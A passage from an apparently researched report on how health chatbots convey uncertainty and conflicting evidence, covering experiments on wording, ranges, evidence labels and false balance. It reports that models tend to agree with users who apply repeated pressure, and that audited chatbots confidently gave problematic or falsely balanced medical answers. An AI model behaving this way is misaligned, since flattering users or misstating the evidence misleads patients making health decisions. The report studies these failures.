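Yun, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), using 6,614 pairs of questions and eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took treatments and conditions from 368 Cochrane reviews and gave the models the abstracts of the trials behind each review. Some pairs asked directly about effectiveness, safety or cost. Others mentioned a friend, a doctor or online testimonials, as in "My friend said X worked great for Y. Will it work for me too?" and its negative counterpart. Another model, Gemini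 2.5 Flash, then classified each answer by whether it described the outcome with the treatment as higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

Because a model can give different answers to an identical question, the researchers first measured a baseline by asking the same positive question twice. The two conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time. When one question was positive and the other negative, agreement fell to 72.0%. Framing therefore had a real but modest effect, and the larger problem was that nearly a quarter of pairs disagreed even when the wording was the same.

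Framing mattered more when the user applied repeated pressure. In the longer conversations, the user asked how effective (or ineffective) a treatment was, cited a friend and online testimonials, sought agreement that it was safe (or dangerous), then thanked the chatbot for its advice and announced a decision. Agreement between the two conversations was 78.4% when both were positive and 70.7% when one was negative, a gap of nearly 8 points, compared with 3 for single questions. The gap generally widened as conversations continued, though not for GPT-5.1. This is consistent with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user.

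Plain language did not make the effect worse, although Yun and colleagues expected it to. "Womb cancer" and "uterine carcinosarcoma" led to similar levels of agreement, perhaps because every model received the same abstracts. In ordinary use, the wording also affects the search, so a hopeful question may bring back more hopeful pages, which the experiment could not detect.

Some of the disagreement may come from errors by the judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was right 67% of the time on a harder test of the same kind. The team did not systematically check its judgments against human ones. The questions in some pairs are also about different things, because a treatment can have studies showing that it helps and others showing that it harms. But the question type most sensitive to framing paired "How effective is X for Y?" with "How ineffective is X for Y?", and those two questions are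 about the same thing.

### What developers can do, and what it costs

The simplest way to check whether page order affects an answer is to run the question again with the pages in another order and compare the answers. Shuffling the pages once is not enough, because it only gives a different page the advantage of being first. Yang and colleagues found that the first document still had the most influence after random reordering. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) also found a strong position bias in many models, so it tested its conflicting tables in every order.

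Han and colleagues' averages give a rough estimate of how well comparing answers from both page orders would work. Because every flip on a yes/no question turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, the models must have been right in both orders on about 68% of items, wrong in both on about 14%, and flipped on the rest. A system that answered only when both orders gave the same answer would have answered 81% of the questions and got 83% of those right, compared with 77% for a single run in a random order. This method would do slightly better than the trained abstention score did at its 75% setting with the incorrect page first, and it needs no detector.

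The check takes at least twice the computing, and it cannot detect the 14% of answers that are wrong both times. Ten pages can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so a real system would have to test a sample of them, for example by putting each page first once. Developers could check the effect of wording in the same way, by asking the question in both a positive and a negative form.

Ranking the pages by study quality deals more directly with the cause. If models lean towards the first page, it makes sense to put the best one there and leave out the worst. Search systems usually rank pages by how closely they match the question, which is a poor guide to their quality. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) also argues for filtering out contradictory sources. It compared five models' answers to standard patient questions about medicines with official Australian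 leaflets. Answers based on the most contradictory research abstracts shared 4% to 20% fewer words with the leaflets than answers based on the abstracts that best matched the question. This is weak evidence that contradiction itself does harm, because the least contradictory abstracts also lowered the scores, and the scores for the most and least contradictory sets differed by only 2% to 6%. Word overlap is also a crude test of a medical answer.

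Ranking requires ratings, but published GRADE ratings do not exist for every question, and models are unreliable at producing their own. A bad rating is especially harmful here because it puts the wrong page first. When Liu and colleagues had a model judge how trustworthy its sources were before it revised its answers, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%. Ranking also cannot settle a dispute between two official guidelines, which needs separate treatment.

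Another option is to show the conflict to the user, but simply telling the model to do so has little effect. Liu and colleagues gave three models contradictory pages, asked for short reports, and measured the share of claims that some pages supported and others contradicted. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the share was 51% with no special instruction and 50% with detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out disagreement. This is partly because of the measure, which can give a balanced report a worse score by counting each half of "A found this, B found that" as a one-sided claim.

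Finding the conflicts first and then asking for a new answer worked better. Liu and colleagues' system splits an answer into separate claims, checks each one against every page and shows the model where the pages disagree. On the misconceptions test, among questions where it found a conflict, this corrected between 37% and 74% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, and made fewer than 4% of the right ones wrong. The number of checks is the number of claims times the number of pages, and in one run each item took almost 10 seconds, a noticeable wait in a chat. The system also treats all pages as equally reliable, so if used on its own for the magnesium question, it could present the supplement shop and the systematic review as two sides of a debate.

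Abstaining avoids some wrong answers, but it leaves people without an answer, and they may turn to a worse source. At the strictest setting in Han and colleagues' experiment, the models left about three out of four questions unanswered. Even then, when they had only the incorrect page, more than a quarter of the answers they gave were wrong. Abstaining makes the most sense when the answer changes with the order of the pages and the chatbot has no reliable way to rank them. The chatbot can still tell people that its sources disagree and link to them.

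## Choosing words and numbers for uncertainty

Once a chatbot has a rating for the evidence, it has to express it in a form that a person without training can use. It can use a graded phrase such as "probably reduces", a numerical range, the absolute risk with and without the treatment, a label for the quality of the evidence, or a combination of these. Researchers have tested most of these on the public, though in written summaries and news stories rather than chatbot conversations. Which form looks best depends on what the researchers measured. For example, readers may keep trusting a number because they didn't notice the uncertainty around it, and a clear warning may make them less willing to follow the advice.

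### The available forms

Guideline writers and review teams attach a standard phrase to each GRADE level. For a treatment that seems to lower a risk, the phrases are:

| Certainty of evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | "reduces" |
| Moderate | "probably reduces" |
| Low | "may reduce" |
| Very low | "we do not know whether it reduces", or "the evidence is very uncertain" |

In GRADE wording, one word gives the certainty of the evidence and another gives the size of the effect, so "may slightly reduce" means low-certainty evidence of a small effect. A developer could easily instruct a model to follow this convention, but readers don't know that the words have these special meanings. In ordinary English, "this will probably help" describes the listener's own chances, whereas "probably" in GRADE means that the reviewers are fairly confident about an average. A drug that prevents a heart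 attack in one user in a hundred can "probably reduce heart attacks" even though the other 99 get no such benefit.

People differ considerably in how they interpret words such as "likely" and "unlikely", according to research cited in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). The choice between near-synonyms can also matter. When a research team translated an English health summary into Norwegian, they changed "may reduce" to "kan muligens redusere", roughly "can possibly reduce", because "kan" alone can mean either "may" or "can". A quarter of the Norwegian readers said they were very unsure about the effect, compared with 16% of Americans. The team thinks the extra word is one reason, although the two groups differed in other ways.

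Numbers avoid some of this ambiguity. Fretheim, Elgersma and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Wearing Glasses on Risk of Infection With SARS-CoV-2*, asked about half of 3,717 Norwegian adults to wear glasses or sunglasses near other people for two weeks. Of these, 9.6% later reported a positive COVID-19 test, compared with 11.5% of the group asked not to wear them. These two figures are absolute risks, and they differ by 1.9 percentage points. The same result can be reported as a 17% lower relative risk, which sounds far more impressive. People understand absolute risks better than relative ones, according to evidence cited by Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*.

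Adding a range to an estimate shows the uncertainty due to chance. For the glasses, the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.9 points lower to 0.1 points higher. A quality label such as "low-certainty evidence" accounts for flaws in the study's design.

### Trust in the number and in its source

Scientists and officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure and a sentence saying, without numbers, that there was some uncertainty and that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

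In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries at the start of the pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. The range was 10% to 34%. A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, used current and predicted daily deaths. The table gives the change in trust on a seven-point scale, compared with people who saw the figure alone.

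| Experiment | Number, after a range | Number, after the vague sentence | Source, after a range | Source, after the vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | −0.21 (could be chance) | −1.01 | +0.03 (could be chance) | −0.36 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.15 | −0.26 | −0.06 (could be chance) | −0.12 |
| Kerr and colleagues, UK | +0.11 (could be chance) | −0.36 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

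In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, a vague statement of uncertainty consistently reduced trust more than a numerical range did, and both reduced trust in the number more than trust in the people who produced it. The pattern held for immigration figures, a contested subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less overall, but they reacted to the uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. The team also tested a range on the BBC News website, with 1,531 readers of a real article. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain, without reducing trust in it or in the statisticians.

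The experiments did not test ordinary hedges such as "may" and "probably", so they do not show that a chatbot should replace its hedges with ranges. The vague sentence they tested stated that there was uncertainty but gave no idea how much. The closest they came to a normal hedge was "estimated" or "around" before a number. Those words did not reduce trust, but they also failed to make readers see the number as more uncertain, which was their only purpose.

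Ranges may partly have the same problem. In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. In the UK study by Kerr and colleagues, a forecast of 591 deaths a day came with a very wide range, 371 to 1,081, yet people who saw the range rated the forecast as no more uncertain than people who saw 591 alone did. Ranges may preserve trust partly because some readers don't take them in. A chatbot could add what the range means for the decision, for example "so the benefit could be too small to notice".

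Other studies have found that expressing uncertainty can reduce trust in the source. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes one in which people found the messenger less credible when the risk of side effects from an acne medicine was given as a range. A narrow range from a local clinician did not reduce credibility. In another study, Spanish participants trusted the health ministry less when its message about a hypothetical flu outbreak and vaccine used uncertain language. Kerr and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty increased trust, although some earlier studies had.

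Labels for the quality of evidence work differently because they describe the research behind the number. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 6,489 people in the UK. Participants read how many of every 100 people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. Some also read that the evidence behind the figure was of high quality, low quality, or a quality that "could be high or could be low".

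In the third experiment, which compared all of these, the plain "low" label reduced trust in the figure by 0.31 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium effect. Adding a reason, such as disagreement between experts or a lack of data, made no clear difference. The "high" labels raised trust by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. Trust fell about as much when the quality was unknown as when it was labelled low.

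People who see no label therefore seem to react more as if the evidence were good than as if it were weak. Leaving the quality of the evidence out of a chatbot's answer is not neutral, because many users will assume the evidence is good. A fall in trust is also not always a failure, since people *should* trust a number less when it rests on poor research. Wording that leaves their trust unchanged has not made them aware that the research is poor.

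### How much readers understand

Holst and colleagues used the glasses result to test understanding directly. They ran nearly identical trials in the United States and Norway in 2023, and analysed answers from 543 and 452 adults who did not regularly wear glasses. Each person read one of six summaries. An earlier draft of the report, Woloshin, Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Communicating overall and statistical uncertainty*, gives the exact wording:

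- The basic version stated that glasses "may reduce your chance of getting COVID a little".
- The plain-language version added "but we are not very confident about this".
- The GRADE version used "may slightly reduce", followed by "low certainty evidence" and a row of four circles with two marked.

Half of the summaries also gave the margin of error, explaining that glasses might lower the risk by as much as 3.9% or raise it by as much as 0.1%. Participants then chose one of four answers to show how sure they were about the effect of glasses, and the researchers counted "mixed but more unsure than sure" as correct.

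| Version | US | US, with margin of error | Norway | Norway, with margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20.9% | 21.6% | 42.5% | 46.5% |
| Plain language | 37.4% | 27.8% | 52.6% | 36.7% |
| GRADE | 32.9% | 21.8% | 42.3% | 48.0% |

The basic version is the closest to an ordinary chatbot hedge because it conveys uncertainty only through the word "may". About one in five Americans who read it answered correctly, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing. Across both countries, the extra plain sentence raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.82 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.88). The effect of the GRADE label was less certain.

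These results aren't enough to show that plain language works better than the GRADE label. Holst and colleagues compared each version with the basic one rather than with each other, and the groups had only 71 to 101 people. The two versions also differed in more than wording, because only one had the unfamiliar circles. The trials do support adding something explicit about certainty to "may". On a second question, whether enough is known to be sure about glasses, the plain sentence increased correct answers from 67% to 89% in the US. In Norway, 81% were already right without it and there was no improvement, perhaps because "can possibly" already conveyed the uncertainty.

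Showing the margin of error had mixed effects. Of the people who saw it, 27% correctly chose the statement that glasses might reduce the risk a little but might also increase it a little, and the other 73% got the question wrong. Hardly anyone chose that statement without seeing the margin, since they had no way of knowing it was right. Adding the margin to the plain-language version also moved people from "more unsure than sure" to "very unsure", which the researchers counted as a mistake.

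It is debatable whether "very unsure" is a mistake here, since it is a reasonable view of the evidence even if it doesn't match the answer key. The 9.6% and 11.5% in the summaries came from participants' own reports. Fretheim and colleagues had chosen positive tests in the national register as their main outcome, and on that measure the glasses group did slightly worse, at 3.7% against 3.5%. The Cochrane review *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* found a high risk of bias and wide intervals in this trial, and concluded that no one could base policy on it.

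No wording helped readers much in understanding how certain the evidence on harms was. The summaries rated the evidence that glasses don't cause serious falls as moderately certain, but only 31% of Americans and 14% of Norwegians understood this. The Norwegian translation didn't explain that reduced vision might make someone fall, which may have made a serious injury seem implausible and the rating hard to interpret.

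A German experiment gives less reason to expect careful wording to convey uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 1,727 people to read one of eight summaries about an invented tinnitus drug, Oroxil, and analysed responses from 1,633. One version said studies "show" that Oroxil "can" reduce tinnitus, while another said they "indicate" that it "may". The benefit was considered proven by 15% of those who read the first version and 11% of those who read the second, a difference that could be due to chance. About half of each group thought the drug might possibly help.

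Telling readers about a specific weakness, either that the studies were small or that the company had not published all of its research, did not change their view of the drug much either. When a summary listed three weaknesses, 47% of readers thought the drug might possibly help, compared with 56% when it listed two. But the version with three did not differ clearly from the version with one, so this isn't good evidence that listing more weaknesses makes readers more doubtful.

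Büchter and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people don't separate the size of an effect from the quality of the evidence for it. The summaries gave figures for how many patients improved, and those may have distracted readers from the warnings. Earlier work that they cite offers some support for this. Readers of Cochrane's plain-language summaries ignored GRADE's four levels or merged them into fewer, and women using a decision aid about breast cancer assumed that anything with numbers and graphs must be based on good research.

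The position of the warning may also matter. The Oroxil summaries put it after the claimed benefit, whereas opening with the quality of the evidence might have changed how people read the rest. Schneider and colleagues also put their label after the number, but it was a blunt "low" attached to one figure, with little else to read. A chatbot answer that ends six paragraphs with "more research is needed" is closer to the Oroxil summaries.

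Büchter and colleagues suggest another solution, which is to describe an effect only when the evidence is at least moderately certain, and otherwise to call it unclear. This would be simple to apply and hard to misread, but it would give the same answer for a treatment with promising small trials as for one that nobody has studied. Someone asking about magnesium and sleep would not learn that the possible benefit is measured in minutes, which might be all they need to know to decide whether to take it.

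### What people say they would do

Wording had its largest effects on intentions in the glasses trials. Of the Americans who read the basic version without a margin of error, 36% said they would be likely to wear or recommend glasses during a surge in cases. The share was about 20 percentage points lower among those who read the margin of error together with either the plain sentence or the GRADE label. In Norway, the share was 23% for the basic version and 14 to 19 points lower for three of the more explicit versions. The plain and GRADE versions had no clear effect when people were asked about a time with very few cases.

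Schneider and colleagues found smaller changes. Low or ambiguous labels reduced people's willingness to base decisions on the fatality rate by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations in most comparisons, while high labels made almost no difference. In the tinnitus experiment, the intention to take Oroxil barely differed between summaries, averaging 3.32 out of 5 for the most confident one and 3.20 for the one with three weaknesses.

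The different choices participants faced probably explain part of this. Participants in the tinnitus experiment imagined that they had already tried several treatments without success, so a doubtful drug was still better than nothing. People considering glasses could carry on as before. Büchter and colleagues mention an older drug trial in which explaining what the uncertainty meant changed people's intentions by 12 and 19 percentage points, and they suggest that uncertainty may matter more when people are choosing between two treatments. A chatbot should therefore give particular attention to the strength of evidence when someone is comparing options.

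All of these are survey answers. Nobody observed whether participants wore glasses or bought a drug, and people who answer "unlikely" may behave differently when cases are rising around them.

### Is openness worth the cost?

*Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* (Brown, de Barra and Earp, 2022) argues that scientists and doctors should be open about how much medicine doesn't know, unless there is good reason not to be. According to the paper, flawed methods, unpublished trials and conflicts of interest make many treatments look better than they are, and it is often impossible to tell which ones. It cites a review of 363 papers that re-examined established practices, 40% of which found the newer practice no better than what it had replaced. Patients rarely hear about this. In a study of 1,057 consultations, doctors discussed uncertainty in 1% of basic decisions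 and 17% of complex ones.

Frankness could put people off useful treatments or undermine trust in health care, but Brown and colleagues find the concern about trust unconvincing. The experiments mostly support them, at least on trust in the source. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people responsible for a number, and the effect of the vague sentence was small and inconsistent. Schneider and colleagues also found that readers who are told nothing about the quality of evidence tend to assume it is decent, so failing to tell them that it is weak misleads them. When the evidence is strong, a chatbot can say so with little risk to trust, because the "high" labels did not reduce it.

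The worry about useful advice is harder to dismiss, because the share of Americans willing to wear glasses fell by 20 percentage points. That was a bad result only if glasses work, since fewer people would then have used a cheap and nearly harmless protection. Otherwise, the clearer summaries saved people some bother. Holst and colleagues argue that a message meant to inform rather than persuade has to include the uncertainty. A chatbot answering a health question should aim to inform, but it can still point out that a measure costs little and carries few risks, which gives people a reason to try it without exaggerating the evidence.

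A confident answer may persuade more people at first but lose more of them later. Gretton and Mastroianni report that when a COVID-19 vaccine turned out to work less well than people had heard, trust in a government representative fell less among those whose first message had admitted uncertainty.

Brown and colleagues are writing about medicine as a whole, and they stress that not all medical research is flawed. Their argument is no reason for a chatbot to hedge its answers about smoking or insulin, where the evidence is excellent.

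### Readers who struggle with numbers or uncertainty

Some chatbot users have difficulty reading, struggle with numbers or find any uncertainty distressing. There is little direct evidence on what works for them. Holst and colleagues found no credible sign that the wordings worked better for some groups than others when they compared participants by numeracy and education. That is mildly reassuring, particularly since 52% of participants got at least one of three numeracy questions wrong. But the trials spread fewer than a thousand people over six versions and two countries, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

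The samples are a bigger problem, because all of these experiments recruited people who could read a text online and fill in a questionnaire. More than half of the Americans in the glasses trial had a college degree, and the researchers excluded 26% of the people they had randomised, mostly for failing attention checks. Some of those excluded were no doubt rushing through the study for the money. Others may have found the text hard to follow, in which case the trial removed the readers who most needed a clearer version.

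One study described by Gretton and Mastroianni found that casual hedges such as "sort of" gave a worse impression of the speaker than no hedge, but only among people with lower scores for scientific reasoning. Formal hedges such as "may" did not have this effect. An answer simplified into plain language should therefore still make clear how sure the speaker is, as in "We are not very confident about this."

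There is only a hint, from national differences, that disliking uncertainty makes people trust a number less when it comes with a range. In Kerr and colleagues' study, adding a range reduced trust in a number more in South Korea than elsewhere, and South Korea scores high on an index of how uncomfortable a society is with uncertainty. Japan and France also score high, but showed no such pattern. Kerr and colleagues did not examine differences between individuals. For now, a sensible approach is to start with a plain sentence and let the user ask for the numbers, which is easier with a chatbot than with a leaflet.

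### The glasses result in four forms

The choice of form is easier to judge with a single result. These are four ways a chatbot could report what participants in the glasses trial said about their own tests. The first uses only a graded phrase:

> Wearing glasses in public may slightly reduce your chance of catching COVID-19.

This short sentence gives the direction and rough size of the effect, and would suit someone who wants a quick answer. But its only indication of the quality of the evidence is "may", and most Americans who read a similar sentence misjudged how sure they could be.

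A version with absolute risks lets people see what they stand to gain:

> Over two weeks, 96 in every 1,000 people asked to wear glasses reported a positive test, compared with 115 in every 1,000 asked not to.

The reader can weigh 19 fewer cases per 1,000 against two weeks of foggy lenses, and is unlikely to be overly impressed by "17% lower risk". But such exact figures look reliable. The sentence doesn't indicate that chance or poor study design could explain the difference, and some readers take numbers as a sign of good research.

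Adding the range deals with chance:

> Our best estimate is 19 fewer positive tests per 1,000 people, but the true effect could be anything from 39 fewer to 1 more.

The range lets readers see that glasses might do nothing. Judging by the experiments on trust, including it would reduce trust in the source only slightly. Many people would still misread it, as nearly three-quarters misread the margin of error in the trials. The range also leaves out the trial's other problems, which were serious.

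The last form describes the quality of the evidence in plain language and gives reasons:

> Glasses may reduce your risk a little, but we are not very confident about this. People knew which group they were in and reported their own test results, and those asked to wear glasses also wore face masks more often.

The first sentence is close to the wording that did best in the glasses trials. The reasons are facts that a reader can check, and the one about masks is important. In the trial, 39.5% of the glasses group wore a mask at least half the time, compared with 29.7% of the others, so masks could explain some of the difference. But the reader can't tell how much "a little" is, and this version would probably persuade the fewest people to wear glasses.

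All four share a weakness that better wording cannot fix, because they use the self-reported tests and leave out the registered cases. Fretheim and colleagues had a reason to give the self-reports some weight. Norway cut back its testing advice around the time the trial began, so far fewer infections reached the register. But a reader who sees only the more favourable result will get the wrong impression from any of the four. A better answer would combine the forms and include both outcomes:

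> We don't know whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. In a Norwegian trial of about 3,700 people, slightly fewer of those asked to wear glasses reported a positive test (96 per 1,000, compared with 115 per 1,000 in the other group). But officially registered cases were about the same in both groups, and the glasses group also wore masks more often. Glasses are cheap and have few downsides, so you could still choose to wear them.

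This version opens with the state of the evidence, where readers are least likely to miss it, and gives only one numerical comparison. It is also at least four times as long as the first version, and no one has tested whether people would understand it better.

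## Explaining disagreement among studies and experts

The trial of glasses left one estimate in doubt, but on many other health questions, several studies or experts contradict each other. A chatbot then has to report the disagreement, say which side has the better evidence and, if possible, explain why they differ. Leaving the disagreement out makes the answer overconfident, but reporting it badly can make a nearly settled question look wide open.

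### Why disagreement is harder to convey than a range

Suppose two people have tested a new medicine. If both say it helps 30% to 70% of patients, the reader knows the answer only roughly. If one says 30% and the other says 70%, the numbers cover the same range, but at least one of them must be wrong.

In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) showed 100 British and American adults figures for a medicine, a gamble, a share and a pair of headphones, supposedly from two online bloggers. Each participant saw bloggers who either gave the same range or disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the bloggers' credibility at 41 on average when they gave the same range and 24 when they disagreed. Participants also valued the medicine less when the bloggers disagreed, treating it like one with a known 34% chance of working, compared with 44% when the bloggers gave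 the same range.

A range makes people unsure about the medicine, but a disagreement also makes them doubt the sources. Better credentials help only partly. In a second experiment, with 195 people, two doctors who gave the same range were rated 62 for credibility, while two who contradicted each other were rated 51. However, about 36% of participants found the disagreeing sources at least as credible as the agreeing ones, and these people tended to be more trusting in general.

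Participants in these experiments saw the disagreement directly, as two named sources giving different numbers. A chatbot usually describes a disagreement in its own words, so its users may doubt the scientists, the chatbot, both or neither.

### What happens to belief and trust

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications describing 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. In each experiment, some people read a message about science that mentioned uncertainty and others read one that did not. The review sorts the messages into four types and records whether each made people more or less inclined to believe the message, find it credible or follow its advice. The table shows how many publications reported such an effect for their participants as a whole.

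| Type of uncertainty | What a message might say | More inclined | Less inclined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among experts or studies | "Other scientists dispute this" | 0 | 17 |
| Range or probability | "Between 7 and 15 cm" | 7 | 0 |
| Known gap in knowledge | "More research is needed" | 6 | 7 |
| Science can always change | "This is the best information we have today" | 2 | 1 |

Gustafson and Rice suggest several reasons why disagreement stands out. People seem to dislike conflict more than vagueness. They may also form their view by averaging expert opinions, in which case each dissenter lowers the average. Disagreement is also the only one of the four types of uncertainty that gives readers direct evidence against the claim, because it shows that an informed person believes the opposite.

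The table shows how often researchers found an effect, but not how large it was, and many of the experiments were very small. Later work makes the contrast between disagreement and ranges look weaker. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, pooled 43 articles and found that disagreement lowered attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations and ranges lowered them by 0.15. Both effects are small, and the one for ranges comes from only three comparisons. Neither type clearly affected credibility. Disagreement made the science seem more uncertain by 0.41 standard deviations, while ranges did so by only 0.13, which fits the earlier finding that many readers overlook a range.

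Dries, Schneider and colleagues found that admitting uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source (*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, 2026). Of the 28 studies they pooled, 23 found no clear effect in either direction, though most used invented communicators.

Chatbot developers therefore have little reason to hide disagreement for fear of losing users' trust. The greater danger is that readers will overestimate the disagreement. The experiments in the review measured persuasion but not comprehension, so they cannot show how often this happened.

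### Whether the reason for doubt matters

A chatbot could tell the user that a treatment's effectiveness is uncertain because few people have studied it, because experts disagree or because it works only for some patients. *Navigating doubt* (2026) compared these three reasons in an experiment with 946 Dutch participants. Participants imagined having a severe headache that existing medicines did not relieve, then read about a new one. One group read that it would work, and the other three read that its effectiveness was uncertain, each for a different reason.

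People who read the confident message thought the medicine was more effective and were more willing to take it. The three uncertain messages did not differ on either measure, and readers found none of the four messages more credible than the others. Readers' health literacy, science literacy and dislike of uncertainty made no difference.

This seems to conflict with the results for the two bloggers, but the Dutch participants read a single message reporting that experts disagreed, so they never had to choose between two people. Chatbots normally present disagreement in the same way. If the result holds for chatbots, mentioning that experts disagree need not put people off more than mentioning a lack of studies.

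The result also suggests that readers won't work out on their own what a reason for doubt means for them. Participants who read "unsure" apparently drew the same conclusion whatever the reason, but the three reasons call for different decisions. If a medicine works only for some patients, the user should find out whether they are one of those patients. If experts disagree, it helps to know what they disagree about. A chatbot should therefore explain what each reason means in practice.

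### Contradictory health news over time

*Conflicting health information*, a review of research needs, cites a survey in which 72% of American adults reported medium or high exposure to contradictory information about nutrition. Someone who keeps reading conflicting claims about whether coffee, eggs and red wine are good for them may stop listening to health advice altogether.

Rothman, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information*, tested this by following members of the general population over time. Some first saw contradictory health information, and later everyone saw campaign advertisements for behaviours that experts widely recommend. According to Medical Xpress' *Prior exposure to conflicting health information reduces receptivity to recommended health behavior* (2021), those who had seen the contradictory information resisted the advertisements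 more and viewed the recommended behaviours less favourably. The effect was largely explained by what the team calls backlash, a negative feeling towards health research and recommendations in general.

In an experiment with 700 people, Jesch (2023), in *Cascade of confusion*, also found that contradictory messages increased confusion and backlash. The messages' effect on what people intended to do was weak and varied between studies. In a survey from the same project, people who recalled more contradictory information were more likely to say they would follow health recommendations, perhaps because people who care about their health read more about it.

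Surveys also link perceived conflict to distrust. Mainous, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict among experts in health recommendations and corresponding public trust*, analysed answers from 5,842 American adults about which sources they would trust for information on cancer. Among those who thought experts often contradicted each other, 61% trusted government health agencies, compared with 82% of other respondents. Trust in doctors differed little between the two groups. The survey cannot show whether perceived conflict or distrust came first, since people who already distrust an agency may be quicker to notice contradictions.

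A chatbot risks misleading users if it answers every question with "studies disagree". A user who reads this about magnesium, coffee and vaccines cannot tell that the disagreement about vaccines barely exists.

### False balance

Giving both sides of a dispute equal space is fair if they have roughly equal evidence, but it becomes false balance when the evidence strongly favours one. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) point out in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* that coverage can mention the weaker position without creating this problem, as long as it doesn't give that position too much weight.

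The best-known example in health is the dispute over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield held a press conference about his paper, which speculated about a link between the vaccine and autism. *A dangerous balancing act* describes how specialist journalists mostly ignored the story because the evidence was weak. Campaigners then took it to writers without scientific training and urged them to report "both sides". By 2000, MMR accounted for 10% of all science stories in the UK, and non-science journalists wrote more than 80% of them.

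A chatbot can produce the same effect even when nobody is campaigning for it. If a search returns one page for a claim and one against, the easiest summary is "some studies found a link, while others did not". That sentence is true even when one side consists of a single discredited paper. The order of the pages also affects the model's summary, even though it has nothing to do with the pages' quality.

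An audit in *BMJ Open* included false balance among its scoring criteria. In February 2025, the researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok) on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead an ordinary user to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

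CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 49.6% of 250 chatbot answers were problematic. Experts rated 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% (49 answers) highly problematic. Forty of those 49 came from open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Their answers were consistently confident, with few caveats, and they refused to answer only twice.

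That confident tone shows that the two errors can occur together. A chatbot can state firmly that a settled question is open, which makes the false balance more convincing. However, the overall figure combines false balance with inaccuracy and missing information, so it doesn't measure how common false balance is.

The figure is also a poor estimate of what users see today. The researchers wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which most users don't do, and companies have since replaced the models. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) tested four chatbots in March 2026 on 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination. Each chatbot answered between 86% and 98% correctly. That is encouraging, but vaccines were already the strongest subject in the earlier audit, and multiple-choice questions don't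 let a chatbot present two sides. Repeating the open-ended nutrition questions would be more informative.

### Weight-of-evidence statements

Writers usually use a *weight-of-evidence statement* to mention a minority view without making it look equally well supported. This is a sentence that identifies which side of a disagreement most of the good evidence supports, such as "A few small studies found a link, but the larger and better ones did not."

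Experiments on vaccines suggest that this can work. Gustafson and Rice describe one in which an article mentioned the supposed link with autism but also explained where the evidence lay. Its readers thought scientists were more certain and less divided. Van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015), in *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, told American adults that 90% of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe. Support for vaccines rose, although the experiment divided only 206 people among four groups.

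Schmid and colleagues tried two other ways of conveying the weight of evidence, in three experiments with 887 participants, mostly university students. Everyone read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine against it, then watched a mock television debate in which opponents attacked the vaccine. In all three experiments, the debate made people less willing to be vaccinated.

One method was to change the number of guests, so that five defended the vaccine and one opposed it, instead of three on each side. This had no reliable effect, even when all five defenders spoke. The other method was to explain false balance to viewers before the debate and warn that they might encounter it. In both experiments that tested it, the warning reduced the damage to viewers' intentions and to their confidence in the vaccine, and in one it also improved their general attitudes. The effect was small,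 perhaps because the warning did not tell viewers whether this debate was unbalanced. A good reply to the opponents' arguments usually helped more.

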